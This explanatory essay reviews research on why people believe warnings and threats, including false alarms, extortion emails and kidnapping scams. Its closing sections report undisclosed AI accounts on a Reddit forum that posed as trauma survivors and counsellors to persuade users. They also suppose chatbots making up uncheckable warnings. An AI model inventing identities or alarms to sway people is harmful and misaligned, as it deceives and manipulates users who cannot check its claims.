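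A fair test of this tendency has to describe the same fact in two ways, because otherwise the hazards chosen might be more plausible than the benefits. For example, if 3 per cent of people who take up a sport get injured, the other version would say that 97 per cent enjoy it unharmed. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, prepared ten varied facts this way. They recruited 202 unpaid American volunteers through online advertisements for a study called "Truth or Trash? How Believable is the News Today?" and presented the statements as excerpts from the news. Each volunteer saw one version of each fact, mixed with six other statements that made the purpose harder to guess, and rated how true each statement was from 1 to 7.

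Hazards received an average rating of 4.74 and benefits 4.34. The researchers give the effect size as 0.55, or about half a standard deviation, and no single statement was responsible for it. But the difference of 0.4 points equals only about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Both averages were slightly above the midpoint of 4, so people leaned towards believing good news as well as bad. The experiment doesn't show that people will believe an extraordinary warning.

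### Why people might believe bad news more readily

Fessler and colleagues explain the result by comparing the harm each kind of mistake can do. Someone who ignores a true warning may be injured or killed, while someone who heeds a false one usually just takes a needless precaution. With claims about benefits, a person may miss a real opportunity or waste time on an imaginary one, and neither mistake is consistently worse. They argue that natural selection therefore made people more ready to believe warnings, much as manufacturers make smoke detectors that react to burnt toast because missing a fire would be far worse.

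It can make sense to take an easy precaution against an improbable danger if being unprepared would do much more harm than taking the precaution needlessly, but that doesn't make the danger more likely. The evolutionary explanation therefore also depends on the assumption that human minds produce caution partly by making people more inclined to believe a danger is real. The volunteers only rated statements, so the experiment can't show whether they would have taken any precautions.

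A second experiment, with 977 people, produced almost the same difference, 4.59 for hazards and 4.16 for benefits. It also tested the theory's prediction that people who see the world as dangerous are especially ready to believe in hazards. These people were more ready than others to believe in hazards, but not in benefits. The link was very weak, accounting for less than 1 per cent of the variation between people. The causation could also run the other way, since people who believe many warnings may come to see the world as dangerous.

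Other explanations don't require a special readiness to believe warnings. Benjamin Hilbig, who had found a similar effect in Germany, suggested that supporting evidence comes to mind more quickly for negative statements. Listeners may also hear "97 per cent enjoy it unharmed" as a sales pitch. Jaffé and Greifeneder's *Less Than I Expected and oh so True?* describes earlier work in which positive wording reduced belief in political messages and trust in the politicians behind them, because people associated it with attempts to persuade. If so, people are discounting good news rather than finding bad news especially believable. Experiments that compare statements about hazards only with statements about benefits can't distinguish between the two.

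Jaffé and Greifeneder also failed to reproduce Hilbig's effect. They gave 182 students eight true statistics about the health and well-being of German-speaking women, worded either positively or negatively. For example, one statistic was given either as the 30 per cent who text while driving or as the 70 per cent who do not. Students judged 56 per cent of the positive statements true and 50 per cent of the negative ones.

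The researchers suspected that people's judgments depended on what they had expected, so they asked other students to estimate the figures. They then rewrote the negative statements with percentages lower than those estimates and adjusted the positive versions to match. A new group judged 55 per cent of the revised negative statements true and 43 per cent of the positive ones. In a final experiment with 234 people, the researchers set the figures either well above or well below what people expected. People judged negative statements true 57 per cent of the time when the stated problem was smaller than expected, and 45 per cent when it was larger. For positive statements, it made no difference whether the figures were above or below expectations.

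These results suggest that people like to hear that a problem is less serious than they had feared, which works against negatively biased credulity. They show that the choice of facts can reverse the result, but they don't refute the American experiments, because some of the statements, such as one about women's satisfaction with their looks, were hardly warnings. The results also suggest that a speaker who exaggerates a familiar danger may become less convincing.

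### Which stories survive

If people believe and repeat warnings more readily than good news, stories about hazards should become more common over time. Fessler and colleagues looked for this pattern in 220 popular urban legends from six websites. They left out legends about political candidates because campaigns deliberately spread bad stories about their rivals. Seven students who did not know the hypothesis judged whether each legend described a hazard, a benefit, both or neither. The students saw a hazard in 78 per cent of judgements and a benefit in 24 per cent.

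The researchers then examined 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures. Hazards were again more common than benefits (62 per cent of judgements compared with 42 per cent), though the gap was smaller than in the legends.

Both collections fit the theory, but a story can spread without anyone finding it especially credible. Frightening events hold attention and are easier to remember, and people may enjoy telling a horror story whether or not they believe it. Fessler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the pattern comes from credulity and how much from a general attraction to negative events.

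### Whether a warning makes the speaker seem competent

A warning may also affect what people think of the speaker. In *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* (2015), Boyer and Parren asked Americans to compare two descriptions of the same product, supposedly written by different employees. The descriptions gave essentially the same information except in one sentence. For a trek through the Amazon, one writer warned about leeches that cause deep burns, while the other mentioned colourful birds and flowers. Participants then said which writer seemed more competent, or that they didn't know.

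In the first experiment, the other author's sentence was neutral. In the next two, it was negative but did not mention a danger, such as a remark that the Amazon is the poorest region of Brazil. This change tested whether danger itself mattered or whether any negative information would have the same effect.

| Product and the danger mentioned | Chose the author who mentioned danger, over a neutral author | Chose the author who mentioned danger, over a negative author |
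|---|---|---|
| Trek: leeches cause burns | 73% | 71% |
| Computer program: pressing certain keys may damage the disk | 69% | 73% |
| Stew: meat turns bitter if it simmers too long | 56% | 61% |
| Washing machine: fast spin may damage delicate fabrics | not tested | 67% |
| Nappies: wrong folding may cause leaks and rashes | not tested | 49% |
| Seaside resort: guests may find the gates locked | not tested | 43% |

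There was no effect for the last two products, the nappies and the resort. This supports the researchers' explanation, because other people in a preliminary test had rated the "dangerous" sentences about these products as only slightly more dangerous than the negative ones.

However, the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. In the first two experiments, the researchers set chance at one third because there were three possible answers, but hardly anyone chose "don't know", so one half is a fairer comparison. Against one half, the 56 per cent for the stew is not clearly different from chance, though the results for the trek and the program are still strong. The sentences about danger also often gave practical advice that the alternatives lacked. For someone installing a program, knowing which keys to avoid is more useful than hearing that the manual is complicated. Readers may have been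 responding to useful knowledge, which warnings often contain.

In a fourth experiment, 69 people read the descriptions one at a time and rated how useful each was from 1 to 7. Among descriptions read first, those with a warning scored 5.4 and those without scored 5.5. A warning raised ratings only when people had already read a version that left the danger out. A user who hears of a danger from one chatbot may therefore not think the chatbot more competent for mentioning it. She is more likely to think so if she compares its warning with, say, a company's website that mentions no danger.

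In the fifth experiment, 68 participants judged which author was more competent, more honest and more pleasant. They again judged the author who mentioned danger more competent, but they found that author less pleasant and showed no clear overall preference on honesty. Mentioning a danger therefore doesn't seem to make people like or trust a speaker in every respect.

Boyer and Parren suggest that people rarely test information about danger, so someone who gives false warnings can keep a reputation for competence. A trekker who wears thick boots because she was warned about leeches won't find out whether they would have burned her. Participants made these judgements about familiar products, and the researchers only conjecture that the effect would be as strong for real rumours about murders and poisonings. The effect may be weaker for those rumours, because a wild claim can make its author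 look foolish instead of well informed.

### Political differences

In *Political Orientation Predicts Credulity Regarding Putative Hazards*, Fessler, Pisor and Holbrook (2017) tested whether American conservatives believe warnings more readily than liberals do. Earlier work had associated conservatism with seeing the world as dangerous. The researchers wrote 16 statements, 14 of them false, with one hazard and one benefit in each of eight subject areas. The statements included claims that eating carrots significantly improves vision and that kale contains a toxic metal. Participants rated how true each statement was and how large the hazard or benefit would be. The researchers multiplied the two ratings to give a score from 0 to 42.

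In samples of 472 and 476 people, more conservative participants showed greater belief in claims about hazards relative to claims about benefits. Conservatism was related to belief in the hazards but not in the benefits, so conservatives were not more credulous in general. The difference was related to views on social questions such as abortion, but not to views on taxes and spending.

These links were weak. Political orientation, age, education and the other characteristics in the statistical models together explained about 1 per cent of the variation in the first sample and 3 per cent in the second. In the second experiment, the political difference was no longer statistically significant when one statement about terrorism was left out. The overall tendency to believe hazards more than benefits was clear in the second sample, where the average scores were 12.8 for hazards and 11.5 for benefits,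 but not in the first, where they were 12.3 and 12.0. Unlike the 2014 experiments, these compared different facts rather than two versions of the same fact, so the overall difference depends heavily on which hazards and benefits the researchers chose.

The results might also have depended on which party held power. A Democrat was president during both experiments, and some political scientists argue that people are more prone to see hidden dangers when their own side is out of power. If so, liberals should have become the more credulous group after Republicans won the presidency and Congress in 2016.

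Samore, Fessler and colleagues (2018), in *Electoral fortunes reverse, mindsets do not*, repeated the test with 449 people in April 2017 and 436 in December, recruited equally from the two main parties. Conservatives still gave relatively more credence to hazards, and the link was at least as strong as before the election. The link did not depend on any single statement, which reduces the concern about the terrorism item. People confident in their own party's prospects were more inclined towards conspiracy theories, the opposite of what the loss-of-power explanation predicts.

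Samore and colleagues acknowledge that some conservatives may not have felt their side was in power, for example because they believed a "deep state" of officials still controlled the government. The two projects also shared researchers and used the same 16 statements, so a study by a different team with different statements would be a stronger test. Political orientation and demographic characteristics explained only about 4 per cent of the variation, so using a person's politics to predict whether they would believe a warning would often give the wrong answer.

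Independent work has cast doubt on part of the reasoning behind the prediction. According to PsyPost's *Yet another study disputes link between conservatism and negativity bias*, several attempts have failed to reproduce the link between conservatism and sensitivity to negative information. In one, published in 2020, Bert Bakker and colleagues found no direct link between right-wing views and bodily reactions to threatening images. *Being of one mind* (Arceneaux, Bakker and Schumacher, 2024) examined whether political ideology depends on how closely people's bodily reactions match the feelings they report, and found limited evidence that it does. These results don't directly contradict the experiments on credulity, because a person can believe that kale is poisonous without reacting strongly to a picture of a snake. But they make it less likely that a general sensitivity to threats explains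 why conservatives believed more of the hazards.

### The case that people are not gullible

People can be slightly inclined to believe warnings and still be quite sceptical. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues argue that people have mental abilities for avoiding misinformation. They reason that if listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile, and that since people still communicate, listeners must have some protection. Sperber and colleagues distinguish vigilance towards the source, which means judging whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, from vigilance towards the content, which means judging whether a claim fits what the listener already believes.

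Both abilities are less useful when a warning can't be checked. A listener who knows nothing about the subject can still notice a contradiction or an absurdity, but a false story may contain neither. It may even fit well with the beliefs of someone who already thinks the world is full of hidden dangers. In the persuasion experiments, participants' suspicions that a persuader was making things up were almost uncorrelated with how inaccurate the persuader had been, which suggests that vigilance works poorly when a false claim sounds like an ordinary fact.

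Judging the source then matters more, and competence alone does not make a source reliable. Suppose a boiler inspector condemns 90 per cent of dangerous boilers and 5 per cent of safe ones. Her warning has a likelihood ratio of 18, so it raises a 1 per cent chance of danger to about 15 per cent. Now suppose she is just as competent but earns commission on new boilers, and also condemns half of the boilers she would otherwise have passed. She then condemns 95 per cent of dangerous boilers and 52.5 per cent of safe ones, which lowers the ratio to 1.8. The same warning now leaves the chance of danger below 2 per cent.

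People take a speaker's interests into account when they can see them. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster and colleagues had people read arguments attributed to a convicted criminal. He was unconvincing when he argued for weaker courts, which would have helped him, but very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones. In Boyer and Parren's experiments, however, a warning made its author seem more competent without clearly affecting how honest the author seemed. A competent speaker with something to gain could benefit from that impression.

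Hugo Mercier, who worked with Sperber on the 2010 paper, goes further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are hard to influence and that many hold alarming beliefs without acting on them. Many Americans said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was at the centre of a child-abuse ring, but hardly any tried to rescue the children. Mercier distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide behaviour directly, from reflective ones, which people may defend in conversation without much changing how they live. On this view, a high rating on a questionnaire may show that someone finds a claim interesting or likes what it implies about an enemy.

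This is a serious objection to treating ratings of belief as evidence of danger to the believer. Nobody in the experiments on hazards had to give up kale or spend money on a precaution. Still, people may fail to act for reasons other than disbelief. A person who hears about abuse at a distant restaurant may think that rescuing the victims is the police's job, or may be afraid to go there. A warning about her own employer or medicine is different because she can easily act on it. A false alarm can also do serious harm even if very few people act on it.

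### Whether a discounted warning gains force later

Someone who dismisses a warning because of its source may later remember the danger but forget why she dismissed it. Psychologists call this delayed increase in persuasion the sleeper effect. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles attributed to sources they trusted or distrusted. Some students were told that an article on the feasibility of atomic submarines was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. The trusted sources were more persuasive at first, but four weeks later the advantage had disappeared. In a later experiment by Herbert Kelman and Hovland, reminding people of the source brought the difference back, which suggests that they had stopped connecting the source with the message.

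A true sleeper effect requires a message from a distrusted source to become more persuasive over time, say by shifting opinion by 4 points at first and 7 points a month later. A shrinking difference between trusted and distrusted sources doesn't prove that this happened. For example, a message from a trusted source might shift opinion by 12 points at first and 4 points a month later, while the same message from a distrusted source shifts it by 4 points both times. The difference then disappears only because the trusted message became less persuasive. Many researchers failed to find a rise in the distrusted message's effect, and some doubted that such a rise ever occurred.

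In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín used a meta-analysis to combine the results of the available experiments statistically. They found that persuasion increased over time only when the message was persuasive in itself and the reason for distrust was strong enough to suppress its effect at first. The increase was larger when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned of the reason for distrust after the message instead of before it. People who know beforehand that the source is unreliable can argue with each claim as they read it.

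A person who believes a chatbot's detailed warning and only later learns that the chatbot made up such warnings meets several of these conditions. The warning may be memorable, and she may have thought hard about it before she had a reason to distrust it. Because of the sleeper effect, researchers have reason to question her again weeks after a correction. In the experiments in which a second chatbot corrected a conspiracy theory, belief fell sharply, but the researchers measured it within minutes. Those corrections may last longer than a notice about the source, because they rebutted the claims themselves. If a claim can't be checked, though, a notice about the source may be the only correction available.

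### Warnings from an AI

The experiments above attributed their warnings to human sources such as news media, employees and public figures. Some of the results probably apply to chatbots better than others. The effect of describing a fact as a hazard depends on the statement itself, and in the experiment on policy messages, labelling a message as AI-generated did not detectably reduce its persuasiveness. If people believe statements about hazards slightly more than statements about benefits in a newspaper, they may well do the same with statements from a chatbot. The political difference might also apply to chatbots for the same reason, though attitudes to AI could weaken or reverse it.

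Judgements about motives are less likely to carry over to chatbots. People know that an inspector might want a commission, but they may think a chatbot has nothing to gain, even if its operator profits from keeping them worried and engaged. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) cites Molina and Sundar (2024), who found that people who tended to distrust others were more likely to trust content that machines had generated or moderated. Suspicion might therefore protect a person less from a chatbot's warning than from a stranger's, especially if the warning is about what other people are hiding from her.

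False warnings may also damage people's trust in a chatbot less than the wrong quiz answers that made them less willing to follow Claude's advice. If a chatbot falsely warns someone about a hacker and she changes all her passwords, she won't see the mistake when nothing happens. She may conclude that the precaution worked and trust the next warning more.

An experiment could test whether the source of a warning matters by randomly assigning people to receive the same uncheckable warning from a chatbot, a named expert or a stranger. To separate belief from caution, it would need to offer people a precaution that requires them to give something up, and also ask how likely they think the danger is. Comparing these warnings with reports of a benefit from the same sources would show whether warnings have any special advantage when they come from an AI.

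## How people have acted on unverified alarms and threats

On 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a phone alert that a ballistic missile was heading for the islands. It included an instruction to seek shelter immediately and the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". No missile was coming, but the state's emergency agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. Almost none of the recipients could check the alert directly, and they had far more at stake than people who rate statements in an experiment.

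The false alert began with someone acting on an unverified alarm. During a shift change at the agency, a supervisor started an unannounced drill by phoning the staff and posing as an officer from the US military's Pacific Command. He repeated the word "exercise" but also said "This is not a drill". Five workers recognised the call as a drill. A sixth, who later said he had not heard the word "exercise", thought the attack was real and sent the alert. Investigators at the FCC, the US communications regulator, blamed human error and inadequate safeguards. The agency did not require a second person to approve an alert, so one worker could send a warning to the whole state on his own.

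### What people did first

*The Hawaii nuclear alert* (Gissing and Avci, 2018) collected what 207 people had told journalists about their reactions. Of these, 136 described protective action, but this category included calling or texting others. Only 43 mentioned looking for shelter in the building where they were. Sixteen did nothing, seven of them because they thought nothing could help.

People who looked for confirmation mentioned social media (26 people), websites (16), listening for sirens (16), contacting others (15) and television (11). Only three said they had called the authorities, but many more must have tried. More than 5,000 calls overwhelmed Oahu's emergency line, according to MPR News' *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency* (2018). Gissing and Avci estimate that 64 people, or 31 per cent, may not have tried to check the alert at all. Their counts are rough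 because they rely on what people happened to tell journalists, who may have preferred the more dramatic stories.

Surveys also suggest that most people looked for confirmation, while between a quarter and a third did not. For *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) questioned volunteers recruited through social media and email. Most did not take shelter at once and spent time looking for more information, mainly from major news outlets and social media, according to the University of Georgia's *Don’t panic*. The recruitment method is a weakness, because people who answer a survey they find on social media probably use it more than others do. But University of Delaware researchers, who interviewed more than 80 residents and tourists, also found more checking than they had expected. In another survey, 28 per cent of respondents said they had believed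 the alert at first, 45 per cent had been unsure and 27 per cent had not believed it. The share who had not checked any other source was also 27 per cent.

Messages posted at the time don't rely on people's later memories. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) analysed 5,880 tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction and 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. The researchers found four themes in the first period: trying to authenticate the alert (for example, "Is this missile threat real?"), making sense of it, passing it on and expressing fear. They did not report how common each theme was, and they selected tweets by their wording, so some may have come from people outside Hawaii.

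Accounts disagree about whether people panicked. The Hawaii Department of Defense (2018) wrote of the "panic observed" after the alert, and MPR News described drivers abandoning their cars on a highway to shelter in a tunnel. The researchers from Georgia and Delaware thought there had been little panic, and people in the University of Delaware interviews most often described reacting with confusion. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as panic, since running from a car into a tunnel may look like panic but is sensible if a missile is coming.

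### Why people look to others before acting

Disaster researchers call the search for information after an alert "milling". A short alert leaves people unsure whether it is true, whether it applies to them and what they should do. Neighbours may have heard more, and their behaviour suggests what they believe. People may also want to find their families before they take shelter. In Hawaii, 18 of the people in Gissing and Avci's collection did not know what to do, so they needed advice even if they believed the warning.

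Other people's behaviour can mislead if they know no more than the observer does. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke. Only one in ten reported it when they were with two people who were working for the experimenters and ignored it. The students may have taken their companions' calm as evidence that there was no danger.

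During Hawaii's false missile alert, some of the apparent confirmation came from the original mistake. Television and radio stations broadcast a message from the same agency that had sent the phone alert. The state did not sound its sirens, but some military bases sounded theirs, according to the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). If the bases were reacting to the alert, someone who saw it on a phone, then on television, and then heard a siren had only one piece of evidence, though it seemed like three.

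People who heard no siren had better reason to doubt the alert, because the state's plans called for sirens in a real attack. Terrence Evangelista, a construction worker, laughed when he saw others panicking. "No sirens went off, why panic?" he told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2018). He was right, but sirens can fail, and he had little time to check. A missile from North Korea would have arrived within about 12 to 15 minutes. The agency's first public denial, on social media, came after 13 minutes, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. Anyone who waited outdoors for officials to confirm or deny the alert might still have been there when a real missile landed. Going inside first and checking from there would have taken little effort.

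Whether people act on a warning also depends on how plausible it seems beforehand. North Korea had been testing missiles before the Hawaii alert, and the state had begun monthly siren tests six weeks earlier. In Gissing and Avci's collection, 36 people said they had trusted the alert because of these international tensions. In February 2005, by contrast, an equally official alert mistakenly told everyone in Connecticut to evacuate the state. Residents stayed, and most commonly changed the channel or looked for confirmation. There was no crisis to make the alert believable, but the comparison is imperfect because leaving a state is also much harder than going indoors.

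Warnings without an official source can spread when the precaution is easy. After the earthquake in Japan on 11 March 2011, burning gas tanks near Tokyo Bay exploded. A message then told people nearby to carry umbrellas and raincoats because harmful chemicals might fall with the rain. *Rumor Diffusion and Convergence during the 3.11 Earthquake* recounts that many Twitter users passed the message on, although it had no scientific basis. The fire was real and people had posted photographs of it, which may have made the rest of the message more believable. A reader who checked Twitter for confirmation would have found more copies of the same warning. Some people may have shared it without believing it, since sharing took little effort and carrying an umbrella could do no harm.

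### Trust and fear after a false alarm

After the correction in Hawaii, some people on Twitter asked how they could trust the next alert. Some of the people DeYoung and colleagues surveyed no longer trusted their local government to handle emergencies. Most respondents said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning, which suggests that people did not lose trust equally in every kind of warning. But the researchers surveyed people only after the event, and residents may always have trusted tsunami warnings more, so the survey cannot show how much trust people lost because of the false alarm.

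People may also stay anxious after learning that a warning was false. Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver analysed the wording of 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people in Hawaii, from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after it. According to Medical Xpress (2019), anxiety took about 41 hours to settle among people whose tweets had shown the least anxiety beforehand, and 23 hours in the middle group. People who had shown the most anxiety beforehand settled almost immediately. However, tweets measure feelings only indirectly.

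Tornadoes provide better evidence on whether false alarms weaken later responses, because American forecasters issue so many warnings. On average, 75 per cent of these are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly the difference between an average area and a fairly bad one, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent.

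Deaths are a more serious measure than questionnaire answers, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning. Storms that are hard to forecast might cause both more false alarms and more deaths, in which case distrust would explain less of the link between the two. Surveys have had different results. In *Cry Wolf Effect*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that neither the share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether residents took protective action.

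Residents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of how many were false were unrelated to the real figures for their county. People who do not know that their area has many false alarms can hardly be reacting to that fact. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because they pay more attention to warnings of every kind. But people may exaggerate how carefully they respond, so the survey does not rule out the effect on casualties. The evidence supports a modest worry about false alarms, but gives little reason to think that people stop listening after one or two.

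In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons explained that forecasters had begun to demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning, so they raised fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and gave people less notice. A warning that is wrong three times in four can still be worth obeying, because a 25 per cent chance of a tornado nearby is far higher than the chance on an ordinary day, and sheltering in a basement takes only a few minutes.

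### Extortion by email

Extortionists profit when people believe their threats. In a common kind of mass email, the sender claims to have hacked the recipient's computer and used its camera to record them watching pornography. The sender threatens to show the recording to everyone the recipient knows unless the recipient pays in Bitcoin. The recipient cannot check the sender's computer to see whether a recording exists.

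In *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies*, Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti (2019) studied 4,340,736 extortion emails that a security company's filter had caught over about four months. The emails contained 12,533 Bitcoin addresses, which are similar to account numbers, but only 245 had ever received money. Bitcoin keeps a public record of every transaction, so the researchers could find other addresses that the same people probably controlled. They then removed transfers between the extortionists' own addresses and payments well outside the range of the demands.

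This left 2,252 to 2,346 payments over 11 months, worth $1.30 million to $1.35 million in total, or about $577 each. The researchers consider this a minimum because they had only a sample of the emails, though they acknowledge that some of the money might have come from other frauds.

Many of the emails included a password as supposed proof of the hack. The researchers compared a random quarter of 632,688 such passwords with 21 publicly available collections of stolen passwords. About 51 per cent matched, and the others may have come from leaks outside those collections. A genuine password therefore doesn't show that the threat is real, though the recipient has good reason to change it. Some senders also claimed to be writing from the recipient's own email account, but this doesn't prove that they control it, because a sender's address is easy to forge.

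The way the senders collected the money made their threat even less credible. They used the same Bitcoin addresses in many emails, and an earlier IBM investigation had found 3 million messages that gave the same address. The sender usually could not have known who had paid into a shared address, so paying would have given people little protection even if the recordings had been real.

Nobody knows what proportion of recipients paid. It can't be calculated from the 4.3 million emails, because the filter stopped all of them and the payments came from people who received others. But spam is so cheap to send that the senders could profit even if very few people paid. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues cite a price of $10,000 for 100 million emails, so one payment of $577 covers the cost of nearly 5.8 million. If the senders had sent 100 million a month for 11 months, 2,346 payments would mean that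 about one email in 470,000 led to a payment, yet they would have made more than $1.2 million after paying for the emails.

A payment rate that low would fit the view that people are not especially gullible, but many recipients never see the email, and others may believe it and still refuse to pay or not know how to buy Bitcoin. Some who do pay may think the threat is probably false and pay to be safe. The large total shows that a fraud can succeed even if only a few people are frightened enough to pay, perhaps because they have a real secret that the email seems to describe.

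The few people who pay can lose a lot. Senders demanded an average of $745 in English emails and $249 in Spanish ones, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Senders did not demand more when an email contained a password, which is surprising if they thought the password made the threat more convincing. They reused their Bitcoin addresses across campaigns, so they probably could not tell whether it did.

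### Fabricated proof of a kidnapping

A threat is harder to dismiss if it comes with evidence tailored to the victim. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) describes criminals who text people, claim to have kidnapped a relative and demand a ransom. They often threaten extreme violence unless the family pays immediately. As proof, they send a photograph or video of the supposed captive, made by altering pictures from social media. A close look may show that a scar or tattoo is missing or that the body's proportions are wrong.

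Some criminals send these pictures in messages that disappear before the family has time to compare them with other pictures. The FBI therefore recommends taking a screenshot of any such picture.

TechRadar's *FBI warns of kidnapping scams as hackers turn to AI* presented the FBI's warning about kidnapping scams as one about AI-generated deepfakes, but the warning did not mention AI, and criminals can alter photographs with ordinary editing software. The FBI had warned earlier, in December 2024, that criminals were using AI to clone voices and make short audio clips, either of a relative who seems to be in trouble and asks for money or to accompany a ransom demand.

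In 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, told a US Senate committee about a call in which she was certain she heard her 15-year-old daughter crying for help. A man then demanded $1 million and later lowered the sum to $50,000. While DeStefano kept him talking, other parents around her called the police and her husband, who found the girl safe. Their calls ended the deception by bringing in information that the caller could not control. DeStefano concluded that he had cloned her daughter's voice with AI, but her certainty about the voice can't establish how he produced it.

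The FBI's main advice, which follows the same principle, is to try to contact the relative before considering payment and to agree in advance on a code word that only the family knows. Reaching the relative can settle the matter at once, but failing to reach them is only weak evidence of a kidnapping. Suppose one ransom call in 1,000 is real, a kidnapped person never answers the phone, and a safe person fails to answer 40 per cent of the time. No answer is then 2.5 times as likely if the kidnapping is real, which raises the chance of a real kidnapping from 0.1 to about 0.25 per cent. Criminals can make it more likely that the relative won't answer by choosing a time when they are on a plane or asleep. A code word is a stronger test because a stranger is unlikely to guess it, although a real captive might be too frightened to remember it or might not be allowed to speak.

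### Making a threat and posing one

Professionals who assess threats distinguish between making a threat and posing one. A person poses a threat if they intend to do harm and are working towards it, whether or not they have said so.

The distinction became influential through research for the US Secret Service. Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil examined 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans, or had come close to doing so, between 1949 and 1995. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or the police, and none of those who carried out an attack had done so. In 2002, the Secret Service and the Department of Education published a study of 37 attacks at American schools. Seventeen per cent of the attackers had directly threatened their targets beforehand, but in 81 per cent of the attacks, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning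 it.

These figures show how many attackers had made threats, not how many people who make threats go on to attack. They also leave out anyone who made a threat and was then stopped, so they do not show that threats are harmless. Fein and Vossekuil concluded that investigators should look at what a person is doing as well as what they have said. Investigators ask whether the person has a grievance, has acquired a weapon, has followed the target or has told friends about a plan.

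Assessors lack most of that information when a threat is anonymous, so they have to begin with the message. In *The School Shooter* (2000), Mary Ellen O'Toole of the FBI recommended rating threats as low, medium or high according to how direct, detailed and plausible they are. A vague or inconsistent message ranks low, while one that names a victim, a time and a method ranks higher, especially if it suggests that the sender has already taken practical steps, such as watching the victim. As the passwords in extortion emails show, detail alone is weak evidence unless only someone with access to the building or the victim could know it. Assessors can also try to identify the sender. If they succeed, they can ask the usual questions about intention and ability.

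On 15 December 2015, school officials in Los Angeles and New York received similar emails threatening attacks on their schools with guns and bombs. Los Angeles officials closed all the city's schools while police searched the buildings, keeping about 640,000 pupils at home. New York officials judged the threat a hoax and kept their schools open. They pointed to implausible claims and to mistakes they thought a real Islamist extremist would not make, such as writing "Allah" without a capital letter.

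No attack took place in either city. Los Angeles may still have been reasonable to close its schools, since it had to decide within hours and only 13 days after two attackers had killed 14 people in nearby San Bernardino. If New York had been wrong to keep its schools open, children could have died. But closing schools also does less visible harm. Parents miss work, some children lose their meals or supervision, and hoaxers learn that one email can shut down a city's schools. If officials close schools for every such email, the harm will soon be serious, and parents may take less notice when a threat is real.

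Officials can also respond without closing every school. They can search buildings or send more police while they investigate, without announcing that an anonymous message was the reason. These measures offer some protection if the threat is real and give a hoaxer much less of what he wants.

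## What chat logs, field trials and audits of chatbots show

Conversations with chatbots are mostly private, unlike false alarms and extortion emails, which leave public traces such as emergency calls and payments. This makes it hard to find out how often chatbots make uncheckable claims in ordinary use and what people do about them. Researchers have used four methods that measure different things: secretly entering bots into an online debate, sorting company records with software, reading transcripts that users donated, and testing chatbots with an invented user.

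### Undisclosed bots on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They can award a "delta" to any reply that changes or seriously challenges their view. In April 2025, the moderators announced that University of Zurich researchers had been running AI accounts on the forum without telling anyone. The forum bans undisclosed bots, and the researchers contacted the moderators only after collecting their data, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

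Some of the bots invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Readers of an anonymous forum could not check such claims, which a moderator called "manifestly untrue" in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A false identity can work as false evidence, because readers may assume that a survivor describing how courts treat survivors is speaking from experience, and give her opinion more weight than a stranger's.

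The bots posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder. The researchers reported in a draft paper that the bots were three to six times as persuasive as human commenters, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The university began an investigation and said the researchers themselves had decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

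The people who awarded these deltas were not paid and did not know they were in an experiment, an advantage over most persuasion research. But the paper is still an unpublished draft without named authors. People who post on this forum have asked for counterarguments, so they may change their minds more readily than others. A delta also doesn't show how much an opinion changed or whether the change lasted.

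How AI compares with humans depends heavily on which humans the researchers counted. Commenters who quickly write a single sentence would lower the human average. In the experiments on British policies, AI's effect was only about one and a half times that of elite debaters.

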